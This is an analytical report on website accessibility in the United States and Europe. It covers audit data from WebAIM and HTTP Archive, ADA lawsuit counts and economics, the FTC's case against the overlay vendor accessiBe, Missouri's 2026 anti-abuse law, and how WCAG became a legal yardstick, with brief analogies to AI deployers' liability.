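WebAIM also groups home pages by subject and by top-level domain. The table gives average errors per home page. Retail Focus reported the 2026 figure for shopping sites, the public-sector magazine GPSJ reported the one for government sites, and Charity Times' *Charity websites among better performers for accessibility but challenges remain, analysis shows* reported the one for charity sites.

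| Group | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gov addresses | 21.3 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 18.5 |
| .edu addresses | 30.1 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| Government, by subject | – | 35.7 | 37.2 | 42.4 |
| Charities | – | – | 40.0 | 43 |
| Personal finance | 50.2 | 49.2 | 37.7 | – |
| Shopping | 72.9 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 71 |
| All home pages | 50.8 | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |

The .gov and .edu addresses belong to American public bodies and educational institutions, many of which have specific legal duties, even if enforcement is weak. In 2019 these sites already had fewer errors than the web as a whole, averaging 30.5 and 37.1, and they have kept improving while the web as a whole has not. The "government" category also includes sites without .gov addresses, which may be why its average is twice that of .gov sites.

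It is unclear whether regulation also explains the good result in personal finance, even though banks are used to compliance work. Finance sites were close to the average in 2022 and only 13% better than it in 2024. Their errors fell by nearly a quarter in 2025, but WebAIM replaced its classification service with an AI system that year, so the improvement may come partly from a change in which sites were counted as personal finance.

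Charities are better evidence against a purely legal explanation. No special mandate covers them as a group, yet their websites do about as well as those in the government category. Charity Times attributes this to their focus on inclusion, though their pages may also be simpler.

Shopping sites have perhaps the strongest commercial reason to be accessible, because a customer who can't use the page can't buy anything. In a study by the agency Nexer Digital, reported by Retail Focus, 81% of disabled users struggled to complete purchases. Yet shopping sites have been last or close to last in accessibility rankings for years, which suggests that lost sales aren't enough to motivate their owners.

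Online shops do have harder pages to maintain, because they use many images, filters and forms, and their stock changes constantly. Advertising adds code that the site owner didn't write. Home pages using Google's AdSense averaged 65.5 errors in 2025, and those using the advertising company Criteo averaged 80.7. Not all advertising is associated with more errors. Pages using LinkedIn's system averaged 42.8, which suggests that the type of site matters as well as the adverts. The site-building tool matters too, and WebAIM's sector averages don't adjust for any of these factors.

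Organisation size may be another factor. Evinced's *Some good-ish news for GAAD 2026* (2026) scanned the home pages of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and found an average of nearly 20 issues. Evinced sells accessibility software and used its own scanner, so its number is not directly comparable with WebAIM's 56.1. Large companies plausibly do have fewer issues, since they can afford accessibility teams and have more customers to complain. They also have legal departments that worry about lawsuits, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of law.

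Changes within a sector are somewhat more informative than differences between sectors, because they compare sites of the same kind. WebAIM (2022) reported that average errors fell in two years from 66.1 to 46.4 on food and drink sites and from 90.5 to 72.9 on shopping sites. It suggested that a surge in lawsuits against food and drink businesses was partly responsible for their improvement. These falls of 30% and 19% were larger than the 15% fall across the whole web between 2019 and 2022. Neither sector kept improving at that pace, and in 2025 food and drink sites averaged 50.4 errors and shopping sites 71.2.

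English-language home pages averaged 39.8 errors in 2025, while Russian ones averaged 84.6. American litigation might explain part of the gap, but Wissiak observes that most material about web accessibility is in English, which might also explain part of it.

### Two other audits

HTTP Archive's study covers far more sites than WebAIM's and includes some pages beyond the home page. It runs Google's Lighthouse tool, which relies on a scanner made by Deque. Despite the different method, the two agree on most points that both measured in 2025:

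| Measure, 2025 | WebAIM | HTTP Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with low-contrast text | 79.1% | 69% (mobile) |
| Sites that state their language | about 85% | about 86% |
| Images with no alternative-text attribute | 18.5% | 13–14% |
| Form fields with no accepted label | 34.2% | about 25% |

Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in definitions. For instance, HTTP Archive counts the grey hint inside a form field as the field's name, but WebAIM does not. HTTP Archive also found that .gov and .edu sites ranked highest and that sites overall were changing very slowly. The median site's Lighthouse accessibility score rose by 1% in a year, to just over 85%. That score is a weighted average of automated tests, so it does not mean that 85% of the site is accessible.

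Browsers by default outline the selected link or button so that people using a keyboard can see where they are. HTTP Archive found that 67% of sites in 2025 contained code that removes this outline, up 14% from the year before. Some of these sites substitute their own marker, but others leave keyboard users without one. Similarly, 19% of mobile sites restricted zooming, which people with low vision rely on, though that share is slowly falling. Neglect doesn't explain either result, because developers had to write code to remove or restrict these features.

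*Colour Contrast on the Web* (Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez, 2026) is a smaller audit that looked only at colour. It started with the 500 domains that appear most often in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found usable colour data on 240 home pages. Of 4,327 pairs of text and background colours, 40.9% fell short of WCAG's threshold for normal text, and only 20.4% of the sites passed on every pair. Many of the failures were close enough to the threshold that a slightly darker shade would have fixed them.

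This method is much cruder than WebAIM's. Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez read the colours written into each page but not those in separate style files. If a page gave only the text colour or only the background colour, they assumed a white background or black text for the missing one. Several of their worst sites failed on a single pair with a contrast of 1 to 1, meaning the text and background were equally bright. Those failures may come from a wrongly assumed colour rather than from what visitors see. Their 14 government sites did worse than average, contrary to the larger audits, but 14 sites checked this way are weak evidence. All three audits found that most websites, including very prominent ones, have text that is too faint.

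### What owners do with little legal pressure

No audit shows what website owners would do without any law. American businesses could face claims under the ADA throughout these years, and other countries had their own laws. Assuming legal risk encourages accessibility, purely voluntary adoption would be lower than the audits found.

Website owners have voluntarily adopted many individual accessibility features, at least in part, but have very rarely met the whole standard. Only about 5% of home pages passed the scan in 2025, and fewer would have passed a full check. But owners had labelled about two thirds of their form fields that year, and roughly two thirds of images had no detectable problem with their alternative text. Adoption looks lower when measured by page than by feature because a single missed image is enough to fail a page.

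The type of safeguard therefore matters for AI deployers. A notice that customers are talking to a machine is like the language attribute, because a business can set it once and leave it. Reviewing a chatbot's conversations for users in crisis is more like writing alternative text, since it has to be done every day.

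## Lawsuits against website owners in the United States

The American owners in those audits always faced some legal risk, because the Department of Justice has held since 1996 that Title III of the ADA covers business websites. But the department has never set a technical standard for those websites, and it brings few cases itself. Disabled customers and their lawyers bring most of the lawsuits, several thousand a year. American websites therefore show how businesses respond to a general duty that private parties can enforce, rather than to a mandate with a stated standard.

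### What a plaintiff can win

A blind customer who cannot complete a purchase on a shop's website can sue the shop in federal court. If she wins under the ADA, the judge can order the shop to fix the site and pay her lawyer, but cannot award her damages. Some state laws allow damages, which is one reason Sommerfield and colleagues give for the growing number of suits in state courts. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act allows $4,000 per incident, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

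Congress made losing defendants pay the plaintiff's lawyer because people who need civil rights laws often can't afford a lawyer. As a result, the lawyer usually has more money at stake than the client. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services and tracks the lawsuits, says damages typically run to four or five figures in states that allow them. It says lawyers' fees make up most of the cost of a case.

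Owners have few defences, since most sites do have faults. They have sometimes succeeded by arguing that the plaintiff has no standing, meaning no personal stake in the case, because the faults never stopped her from using the site or she has no plans to return. Plaintiffs' lawyers write their complaints with this defence in mind. In 2026 Judith Pelaez, a visually impaired woman in Indiana, filed a dozen suits with similar wording against sellers of goods such as vegan cosmetics, baby products and air sanitisers. Disability Scoop's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits Don’t Create Lasting Change, Advocates Say* (2026) describes her complaint against Spoonful of Comfort, which sells gift boxes. According to the complaint, she was looking for a friend's birthday present, but the "skip to content" link didn't work and her software couldn't reach the shopping cart. The complaint also states that she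 still wants to buy the package.

Very few cases reach trial, because settling costs a business much less than defending itself. According to *The Economics of ADA Website Claims* (Rosenthal, 2026), an interview with a defence lawyer, plaintiffs' lawyers work out before sending a first letter what they will ask for, what a defence would cost and whether the company tends to fight.

### Target, Domino's and businesses without a shop

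The National Federation of the Blind sued the retailer Target in 2006, claiming that blind people could not use much of its website. Target settled for $9.7 million. Chris Danielsen, the Federation's spokesman, told the Post-Tribune that the case led to cooperation and real changes. The Federation's settlements are public and list the steps a company must take, and the Federation checks that the company takes them.

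Domino's Pizza fought for longer after Guillermo Robles, a blind customer, sued over its website and app. LFLegal's *Another Big Win in the Domino’s Pizza Accessibility Saga* (2021) follows the six-year case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in October 2019, which sent it back to a federal trial court in California. In June 2021 Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that the ADA applied to the website because it helped customers get the goods and services of Domino's physical restaurants. The company argued that blind customers could order by phone, but Robles had twice spent more than 45 minutes on hold before giving up. Bernal ordered Domino's to make the site meet WCAG 2.0 and to pay Robles $4,000 under California law. The two sides settled the rest of the case a year later on undisclosed terms.

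Bernal found a violation partly because nobody, including the company's own expert, had found the site fully accessible. Very few websites would pass that test, because only about 5% of home pages pass even an automated scan. Kristina Launey, a defence lawyer, and UsableNet describe a looser duty to communicate effectively with disabled customers, which a business might meet with an imperfect site and a well-staffed phone line. Without a standard from the Justice Department, an owner can't be sure which reading a judge will adopt.

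Courts also disagree about whether Title III covers businesses that operate only online. The federal appeals court for California and other western states requires a connection between the website and a physical place. Appeals courts in some other regions have indicated that Title III may cover online-only businesses, and most trial judges in New York have held that it does. Vu, Launey and Ryan note in *Federal Court Website Accessibility Lawsuit Filings Continue to Decrease in 2024* that a federal court in Minnesota agrees with those New York judges.

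### How many suits, and who files them

Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses in these cases, has counted federal website suits every year since 2017. Launey and Vu, two of its partners, give these totals:

| Year | All federal courts | New York | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 | 335 | 325 | 9 |
| 2018 | 2,258 | 1,564 | 576 | 10 |
| 2019 | 2,256 | 1,358 | 529 | 121 |
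| 2020 | 2,523 | 1,694 | 302 | 223 |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 2,074 | 185 | 360 |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 2,560 | 310 | 126 |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 2,152 | 385 | 30 |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 1,564 | 470 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 1,021 | 961 | 4 |

Filings depend heavily on where plaintiffs expect to win, and recent changes in filings have little to do with how accessible websites are. California's federal courts received 360 suits in 2021 but only three in 2024, probably because of the rulings on online-only businesses, according to Launey and Vu. New York's federal judges have recently demanded more detail about standing, and many plaintiffs there have moved to state courts. Launey and Vu attribute the national rise in 2025 to lawyers who are new to the field.

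The totals also vary by source. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* lists 3,195 federal suits, close to Seyfarth's number, plus 1,919 in the state courts of New York and California. Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026), citing UsableNet's research, projects more than 6,000 in 2026. Accessibility.com's *2024 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* (2025) lists only 1,202 federal and state suits in 2024, less than a third of UsableNet's total for that year. Accessibility.com counts only cases it can match to a court docket, and it excludes suits about hotel websites that fail to describe the hotel's physical accessibility. None of the counts includes demand letters that businesses settle before a suit is filed.

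By every count, a few law firms file most of the suits. UsableNet's *2024 Year End Report* attributes 77% of that year's cases to ten firms, while Accessibility.com attributes 62% of its smaller total to five. According to Barclay Damon's *Website Accessibility Lawsuits*, three New York firms, Mizrahi Kroub, Gottlieb & Associates and Stein Saks, have filed more than 8,300 similar suits in federal court. For comparison, Seyfarth's total for 2017 to 2025 is about 22,400. Vu (2026) found in court records that one plaintiff, represented by one law firm, filed all 121 of Missouri's website suits in 2024 and 2025 (*Missouri Passes Law to Deter Abusive Website Litigation*).

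The defendant is nearly always the website's owner. A small business probably hired a web agency to build its site, but under current law the agency isn't responsible for accessibility. A 2023–2024 California bill would have extended liability to website developers, but it stalled. In AI terms, the deployer bears the risk even when a developer caused the fault, unless their contract provides otherwise.

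### Whether suits lead to repairs

Researchers have directly tested the effect of lawsuits on only a handful of websites. One comparison covered AOL, Southwest Airlines, Priceline, the retailer Claire's and MARTA, Atlanta's public transport authority. The researchers scored up to two archived copies of each site per year from the years around its lawsuit, covering the home page and the pages directly below it. They compared each site's scores with those of a random group of websites and those of a similar-sized organisation in the same industry that had not been sued. The evidence supported an effect at MARTA, Southwest and Priceline, but was weaker at AOL and Claire's.

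The comparison with a similar organisation is useful because websites change for many reasons besides lawsuits. But five sites chosen for convenience can't represent thousands of defendants, and a large organisation facing a prominent case has more reason to fix its site than a small shop with a confidential settlement. Plaintiffs may also sue when a site is unusually bad, in which case it would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

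A lawsuit might also influence companies that aren't being sued. *Healthcare Web Accessibility* (Frank, Segal and Weismann, 2010) examined healthcare companies before and after the Target case began, alongside companies in other industries with a reputation for social responsibility. It found significant differences in how healthcare companies approached accessibility. Those differences suggest that companies respond to legal risk in different ways, but they don't establish that the Target case improved healthcare websites as a whole.

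No newer study appears to have compared sued websites with similar ones that weren't sued, although plaintiffs have filed more than 20,000 federal suits since 2017. Researchers could make this comparison using Accessibility.com's free database of cases, WebAIM's annual scans, which go back to 2019, and web archives, which hold older copies of many sites. Comparing states would be harder, because a California business that sells to New Yorkers can be sued in New York.

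Many defendants face more than one suit. UsableNet found that companies with an earlier suit accounted for about 25% of cases in 2023, 41% of federal cases in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Accessibility.com's figure for 2024 was 48%. One explanation is that companies paid the first plaintiff but did not fix their websites. A settlement with one customer does not prevent another from suing over the same fault. Confidential settlements make this explanation hard to check.

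These percentages don't measure how many defendants failed to repair their websites, because a second suit may concern a different website owned by the same company. They would also tend to rise over time even if most defendants made repairs, because each year adds to the number of companies that have already been sued. By the end of 2024, 82% of the 500 largest online retailers had been sued at least once since 2018, so a new case against one of them was very likely to be a repeat. A better measure would be the share of sued websites that still had the same faults a year later, but none of the trackers reports it.

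Jeffrey Gotlieb, a New York lawyer who represents plaintiffs, doubts that litigation has had a broader "deterrent effect", according to The Economist's *An explosion of lawsuits is not making websites more accessible*. Karl Groves, an accessibility specialist, opposes mass demand letters because they could provoke court rulings that weaken the ADA, but he grants in *Drive-By Demand Letters and Lawsuit Threats Do Not Help Advance Accessibility* that legal threats make websites more accessible almost immediately. Both men could be right, because a threat may lead its recipient to fix something without affecting other owners who never hear of the case.

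### What an owner can expect to pay

Low odds of a lawsuit could explain why most owners do so little. WebAIM's 2025 sample of leading websites contains 435,998 home pages on .com addresses. Dividing the 3,117 federal suits that Seyfarth counted by that number gives a risk of 0.7% a year, or about one site in 140.

The cost of a case is harder to estimate. UsableNet describes four- or five-figure damages, with fees making up the larger part of the bill, so the total could be anything from a few thousand dollars to $200,000 or more. If a case costs $50,000, which is an assumption within that range and not a measured average, the expected cost is about 0.7% of that, or $360 a year.

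Estimates of the cost of repair vary even more. City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, puts it at anywhere from a few thousand dollars to $3 million per site. Expected legal costs of $360 a year would take more than eight years to equal the cost of a $3,000 repair, so an owner who thought only about lawsuits would not repair the site.

Online shops are more likely to be sued. They accounted for 70% of the suits in UsableNet's 2025 count, and applying that share to Seyfarth's total gives about 2,180 suits. WebAIM found 63,153 home pages that used one of three common shop platforms, Shopify, WooCommerce or Magento. UsableNet reports that 36% of the top 500 online retailers received at least one suit in 2025.

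| Group | Chance of a suit in a year | Expected cost at $50,000 a case | Expected cost at $200,000 a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All .com sites in the sample | 0.7% | $360 | $1,430 |
| Shops on three common platforms | 3.5% | $1,730 | $6,910 |
| Top 500 online retailers | 36% | $18,000 | $72,000 |

For an ordinary shop, a $3,000 repair that prevented lawsuits would pay for itself in less than two years. A top retailer can almost count on being sued every few years, but its website is large and changes constantly, so repairs are likely to cost much more. Even $72,000 a year would not pay for many accessibility staff. Shopping sites still average more detected errors than almost any other kind of site, so the higher risk of a lawsuit has evidently not been enough to make most of them fix their sites.

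Including state-court suits would raise the first two rows by about 60%, and including demand letters would raise them further. Many .com addresses belong to foreign businesses that American plaintiffs rarely sue, so the risk for an American owner is higher than the table suggests. On the other hand, many defendants are small businesses outside WebAIM's top million, and many shops use other platforms, so the calculation divides the suits among too few sites. The calculation also leaves out the owner's time, the damage to a company's reputation and the customers a company would gain from an accessible site.

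The comparison also omits that a defendant may have to pay for repairs as well as for the case, so ignoring accessibility sometimes only postpones the expense. It doesn't account for the upkeep that repairs need, or for the chance that someone will sue anyway. Repairs can still help in court. Egan's *Lawsuit Dismissed as Moot Based on Unrebutted Evidence That Website Is Accessible* describes a New York case that ended because the owner submitted evidence of reasonable steps to make the site accessible and the plaintiff offered none in reply. The owner, Moscot, had hired an accessibility firm and kept records of the work, according to *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around*.

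### Overlay widgets

Many owners chose a cheaper response, which was to add an overlay widget to their website. An overlay widget is a script, often added with a single line of code, that runs in the visitor's browser. It changes how the page looks or behaves without changing the website's own code.

Widgets work well for enlarging text, increasing contrast or stopping animations. Supplying missing information is much harder, because the software has to guess. On the checkout page with the unlabelled button, a widget might recognise the picture and add the label "shopping cart", though pressing the button pays for the order. Sommerfield and colleagues add that widgets often create new barriers for people who use screen readers.

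accessiBe, founded in Israel in 2018, sold one of the best-known widgets. Its standard plan cost $490 a year for a site of under 1,000 pages, not far above the $360 in the rough calculation for an average .com site. The company claimed that its widget met 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately and that its AI would take care of the other 70% within 48 hours. It also promised to scan the site again every day, so that new pages would comply too. Its home page claimed the trust of 167,743 small businesses and "industry leaders".

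The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, disputed these claims. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, the widget sometimes failed to make basic components such as menus, headings, tables and images comply with WCAG. The FTC also accused accessiBe of paying for reviews that looked independent. It proposed a settlement in January 2025 and later approved the final order by three votes to none. The FTC required accessiBe to pay $1 million and barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG.

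accessiBe can still sell the widget. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, points out that the company would have $50.3 million of its 2024 revenue left after the payment, so a competitor might reasonably treat such a penalty as a cost of doing business. The FTC intended the money as redress for consumers, which in this case means the website owners who had bought the product. Its case was about misleading those customers, and it did not require anybody to repair a website.

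Widgets did not make website owners immune to lawsuits. UsableNet, which sells competing services, counted about 700 suits against sites with widgets in 2023, 1,023 in 2024 and 1,416 in 2025, when they made up about 28% of all the cases it tracked. These counts don't show whether a widget raises or lowers the risk of a suit, because that also depends on what share of similar websites has one.

Widgets sold well because website owners wanted protection from lawsuits and could not judge whether a product worked. AI deployers could end up in the same position if the law made them liable for harm without describing adequate safeguards. A vendor's certificate or an automatic filter would be easy to buy and would look like compliance, while testing the system properly would take time and expertise.

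### Negotiation instead of a lawsuit

Lainey Feingold, a disability rights lawyer who runs the website LFLegal, has spent more than two decades using an alternative to lawsuits called structured negotiation. Disabled customers and their lawyers work out an agreement with a company before anyone files a suit. The method grew out of talks with banks about cash machines that read instructions aloud to blind customers. In 2000 Feingold and others used it to negotiate an agreement with Bank of America that she describes as the first on website accessibility.

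Once the two sides agree, Feingold expects a public agreement or statement, and follow-up to make sure that the changes last, because each new release of a website can bring back old faults. This is the main difference from a mass-produced lawsuit, since a firm that files hundreds of suits and settles each one quickly has no time to do this. Similarly, the National Federation of the Blind in 2019 urged lawyers to contact businesses before suing where possible and to make settlements public, with specific steps and a timetable. Danielsen recommends that customers tell a website's owner what is wrong without mentioning the law.

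This approach suits a large bank, which has a legal department, a reputation to protect and enough customers that one agreement can help many blind people. Nobody could negotiate at such length with thousands of small shops. Companies also have more reason to negotiate if they know that the other side could sue, and Feingold says the method depends on strong civil rights law. Her successes are therefore not evidence that companies would cooperate without a legal duty. No study has compared the websites that came out of these negotiations with those of companies that went to court.

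### Critics, defenders and a period for repairs

Small-business owners are the most sympathetic critics of these lawsuits. Grossman (2026), whose business was already struggling when she was sued, agrees that blind people should be able to use websites. But she complains that the law never defines an accessible website, which leaves owners dependent on consultants, software vendors and lawyers. City Journal argues that vague rules and high legal fees also deter businesses from improving access. This could be true of owners who expect to be sued whatever they do, but the magazine gives no evidence that websites became worse as a result.

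Some disability advocates are nearly as critical. Teresa Torres, who runs the Indiana advocacy group Everybody Counts, told the Post-Tribune that businesses pay their settlements and nothing changes. Feingold worries that the public will come to see disabled people as greedy and that legislators will respond by limiting the right to sue. In a larger case, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $5.15 million after five years of litigation, but only blind people in California could claim any of it, and a significant part was to go to lawyers and administration. LFLegal (2025) reports that the Justice Department asked the judge in 2026 to reject the settlement because it offered "little value to most blind class members".

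Defenders of the lawsuits point to the barriers that disabled people face online. Jason Marshall, who represents Pelaez, says that each of his clients tried to buy something and could not, and that companies tell him they will fix the faults. The settlements are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies have fixed them. Groves (2025), in *Digital Accessibility Is a Civil Right*, argues that shopping, job applications and medical appointments have moved online, so a right of access limited to physical premises would be worth much less than Congress intended. A plaintiff who files a hundred suits may also have encountered a hundred inaccessible websites, since such sites are common.

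The strongest practical argument for private lawsuits is that little else enforces the law. Sommerfield and colleagues expect the Justice Department to bring few cases against businesses under the current administration. Without private suits, most website owners would face almost no legal pressure. It therefore matters whether a reform discourages only worthless suits or all of them.

Many critics want a cure period, which gives an owner time to repair a site before a suit can succeed. Weil's *Preserving Protections* recommends federal and state cure periods, along with clearer regulations and stricter tests of standing. Members of Congress have proposed cure periods several times over the past eight years, but disability organisations object that the delay would leave barriers in place for longer.

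Missouri adopted a version in May 2026. The Missouri General Assembly's *Act Against Abusive Website or Web Content Access Litigation* (2026) lets a resident or registered business that faces a website suit bring its own case against the plaintiff or the plaintiff's lawyers. The court must decide whether the original suit was mainly intended to obtain a payment by exploiting the cost of defending it. It can consider how many similar suits the same people have filed and whether they gave the owner a chance to fix the site. If the court finds the suit abusive, it can award the owner's legal fees and add a penalty of up to three times that amount.

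If an owner takes substantial steps in good faith to fix the fault within 90 days of a written notice, a later suit is presumed abusive, though the plaintiff can rebut that presumption. Vu reads this as effectively making plaintiffs wait 90 days before suing. The owner loses the presumption if the fault remains when the period ends. In this respect the Act may do more for blind customers than a confidential settlement, because the owner has to repair the site to gain protection.

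But the Act also makes it safer to do nothing until a complaint arrives. An owner who can avoid liability by fixing the faults listed in a notice within 90 days has little reason to look for faults beforehand, or for unlisted ones afterward. The effect on repairs therefore depends on how many customers send notices, and few lawyers will help write them if they can't collect a fee. The legislature did acknowledge the complaint about vague rules by having the protection for registered businesses expire if the Justice Department issues a website standard under Title III.

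The Missouri bill passed unanimously, according to the small-business association NFIB, and took effect on 28 August 2026. Kansas passed a similar law in 2023, but Vu found no case brought under it, and Kansas had few website suits to begin with. One plaintiff filed all 86 of Missouri's website suits in 2025, so a sharp fall could reflect a single law firm's decision to work elsewhere. Scans of Missouri businesses' websites before and after the Act would show its effect better than the number of suits.

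## How a voluntary web standard became the legal yardstick

If the Justice Department ever sets a standard for business websites, it will almost certainly choose WCAG, which judges, plaintiffs' lawyers and many governments already use. W3C wrote WCAG as voluntary guidance and has no power to enforce it. The guidelines became binding because regulators, courts and large buyers referred to them, often years after W3C finished them.

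### Who writes the guidelines

Companies, universities, charities and government agencies pay to be members of W3C, and many lend staff to its working groups. The Accessibility Guidelines Working Group writes WCAG with help from invited experts. W3C (2026) published the newest draft in September. Its editors include people from Intel, the Library of Congress, the Dutch government agency Logius, and UsableNet, whose accessibility business stands to gain from a demanding standard.

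A new version starts as a Working Draft, which anyone can read and comment on. At this stage neither W3C nor its members endorse the text. When the group considers the draft complete, the draft becomes a Candidate Recommendation. The group then gathers evidence that real websites can meet each requirement. W3C's members review the draft next, and if they approve, W3C publishes it as a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard.

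### The contrast rule

Each requirement in WCAG 2 is a statement that is either true or false of a page, and belongs to Level A, AA or AAA, from most basic to most demanding. At Level AA, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. Large text needs only 3 to 1. Kuykendall (2017), in *Section 508 and WCAG*, calls this one of the most rigid rules in the guidelines, because software can calculate the answer:

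contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on a white page therefore has a contrast ratio of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21 to 1.

The mid-grey that web designers write as #777777 has a luminance of about 0.184, so its contrast ratio against white is 1.05 / 0.234, or 4.48 to 1, and text in that grey fails. The next darker grey, #767676, has a luminance of about 0.181 and passes at 4.54 to 1, though hardly anyone could tell the two apart. A sharp threshold will always produce cases like this, but it also means that a website owner, a plaintiff and a judge who test the same pair of colours will get the same answer.

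### From 1999 to WCAG 3

| Version | W3C published it in | Rules and standards that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 1999 | Part of the first Section 508 web rules (2000) |
| 2.0 | December 2008 | EN 301 549 (2014), revised Section 508 rules (2017) |
| 2.1 | June 2018 | EN 301 549 (2018 and 2021), ADA Title II rule (2024) |
| 2.2 | October 2023 | EN 301 549 (2026) |
| 3.0 | Still a draft | None |

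WCAG 1.0 dealt largely with the HTML of its day. Version 2.0 replaced it with testable requirements that apply to any web technology, and the two later versions added more, including several for phones and for people with low vision.

WCAG 3 has been in development since 2016. Some people hoped for a launch in 2023, but AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026) now gives 2028 as the earliest date. Deque's *W3C unveils 174 new outcomes for WCAG 3.0* suggests that it may not arrive before 2030, since version 2.0 took seven years from its first list of requirements. HTML5 Accessibility (2026) reports that working group members doubted in January whether they could reach even the Candidate Recommendation stage within four years. W3C plans to keep WCAG 2 valid for several years after version 3 is finished.

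### How WCAG became binding

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers the technology that American federal agencies buy, build and use. The Access Board, the agency that writes the technical rules for Section 508, issued its own rules in 2000. In January 2017 it replaced them with a requirement to meet WCAG 2.0 at Level AA. Agencies had to comply from January 2018, just over nine years after W3C published WCAG 2.0.

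Much of the rule's influence comes from purchasing. If no product on the market fully conforms, an agency must buy the one that conforms most closely while meeting its needs, and must document its search. Software vendors use a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, to report how fully their products support each requirement. Universities and large companies also request the form, so WCAG affects vendors that sell nothing to the federal government. The rules also require authoring software to prompt its users to make accessible content. Kuykendall suggests that Adobe and Microsoft may have added accessibility checkers to Acrobat and Office to prepare for this requirement.

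Europe started with purchasing too. In 2014, three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, published the first edition of EN 301 549 to set requirements for technology that public bodies buy. The standard covers cash machines, ticket machines, apps and documents as well as websites, but its web requirements come from WCAG. According to arc42's *EN 301 549*, the first edition used WCAG 2.0 and the 2018 edition used WCAG 2.1. The latest edition, published on 2 September 2026, uses WCAG 2.2.

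A European standard gains legal force when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities then presume that organisations meeting the standard also meet the matching legal duties, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Organisations may comply in some other way, but then they have to show that it is good enough. EN 301 549 has this status for public-sector websites and is due to gain it for private products and services covered by the European Accessibility Act. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) expects the Commission to cite the new edition on 16 December 2026. Canada, Australia and Kenya have used earlier editions to support their own laws, according to the European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*.

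Settlements and court orders helped make WCAG the legal yardstick for American businesses. In 2014 the tax preparer H&R Block agreed in a consent decree with the Justice Department to meet WCAG 2.0 at Level AA, and in 2021 the judge in the Domino's case ordered the company to meet version 2.0. These outcomes bound only the companies involved, but other companies' lawyers could infer from them what a court was likely to accept. The Justice Department's 2024 rule went further by requiring state and local governments in general to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, although W3C had published version 2.2 six months earlier.

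### What the standard did without the law

By itself, WCAG gave people a shared definition of an accessible page, which scanning tools, training courses and the annual audits all depend on. It did much less to get site owners to act. Twenty years after WCAG 1.0 asked developers to describe their images, WebAIM still found missing descriptions on most leading home pages, even though some of the owners faced legal risk. Sites on .gov addresses do much better, and many of them belong to bodies with a specific duty to follow WCAG. That duty may not explain the whole difference, because public bodies differ from shops in other ways too.

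Laws also depend on standards. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025, but the Nordic Accessibility Community Group (2026) reports that the Danish regulator was relying on dialogue and did not plan to enforce it actively until the supporting standards were in place.

### When the formula is out of date

The grey #767676 barely passes WCAG's contrast test on a white page, and it also passes on a black one, at 4.62 to 1. APCA, a newer formula that draws on later research into vision, gives the grey about 72 on white but only about 30 on black, on a scale where black text on white scores 106. If APCA is right, WCAG approves some text that people with low vision will struggle to read.

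pawn002 wanted to add APCA to the contrast tool that federal agencies were using. The difficulty was that teams following the newer method could end up formally breaking the rules. pawn002 had to win over the people responsible for speed, for legal liability and for consistency across the organisation, and succeeded only after presenting APCA as extra guidance that left the official test untouched. A W3C subgroup evaluated APCA for WCAG 3, then became inactive without its becoming the standard.

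The legal conflict arises only when APCA approves a colour pair that WCAG rejects. A team that rejects grey on black because APCA scores it badly breaks no rule, since WCAG never requires anyone to use a pair that passes. Even when the two do conflict, both Section 508 and the Title II rule allow alternatives that give disabled people equal or better access. But an agency would have to defend that choice, which it would not have to do for a pair that meets WCAG's 4.5:1 minimum contrast ratio.

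pawn002 also argues that people with low vision had no structured role in revising WCAG. This is overstated, because W3C had a task force on low vision that contributed to version 2.1. The complaint is stronger for people with cognitive and learning disabilities. More than 40 organisations signed a formal objection that WCAG neglected their needs, and W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* still lists covering more of those needs as a goal.

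### Whether to fix a voluntary standard in law

The California bill that would have made website developers liable would also have required businesses to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed it in 2023. ITIF's *Proposed California Law on Website Accessibility Is Well-Intentioned but Misguided* praises WCAG and accepts that an accessible site should cost about the same to build as an inaccessible one. It objects that full conformance is nearly impossible to maintain on a site that changes every day, and that thorough testing is expensive. For example, a restaurant that posts a photograph of its daily specials without a description could be breaking the law. ITIF expects that many restaurants would stop posting the photograph, which would help nobody. It adds that a law naming one version of an evolving standard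 will hold everyone to old requirements.

The worry about removal has some support. In 2017 the University of California, Berkeley, withdrew more than 20,000 recorded lectures from public view after the Justice Department found that many were inaccessible. But no federal rule then required university websites to meet a particular version of WCAG, so a general accessibility duty can also lead institutions to remove content.

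The usual reply to ITIF is that businesses ask for a definite target, and some owners who have been sued have done so. ITIF would leave WCAG as a benchmark for courts to consult, which is roughly how it is used now. Under this arrangement, Domino's learned which version of WCAG it had to meet only when a judge ordered it to comply.

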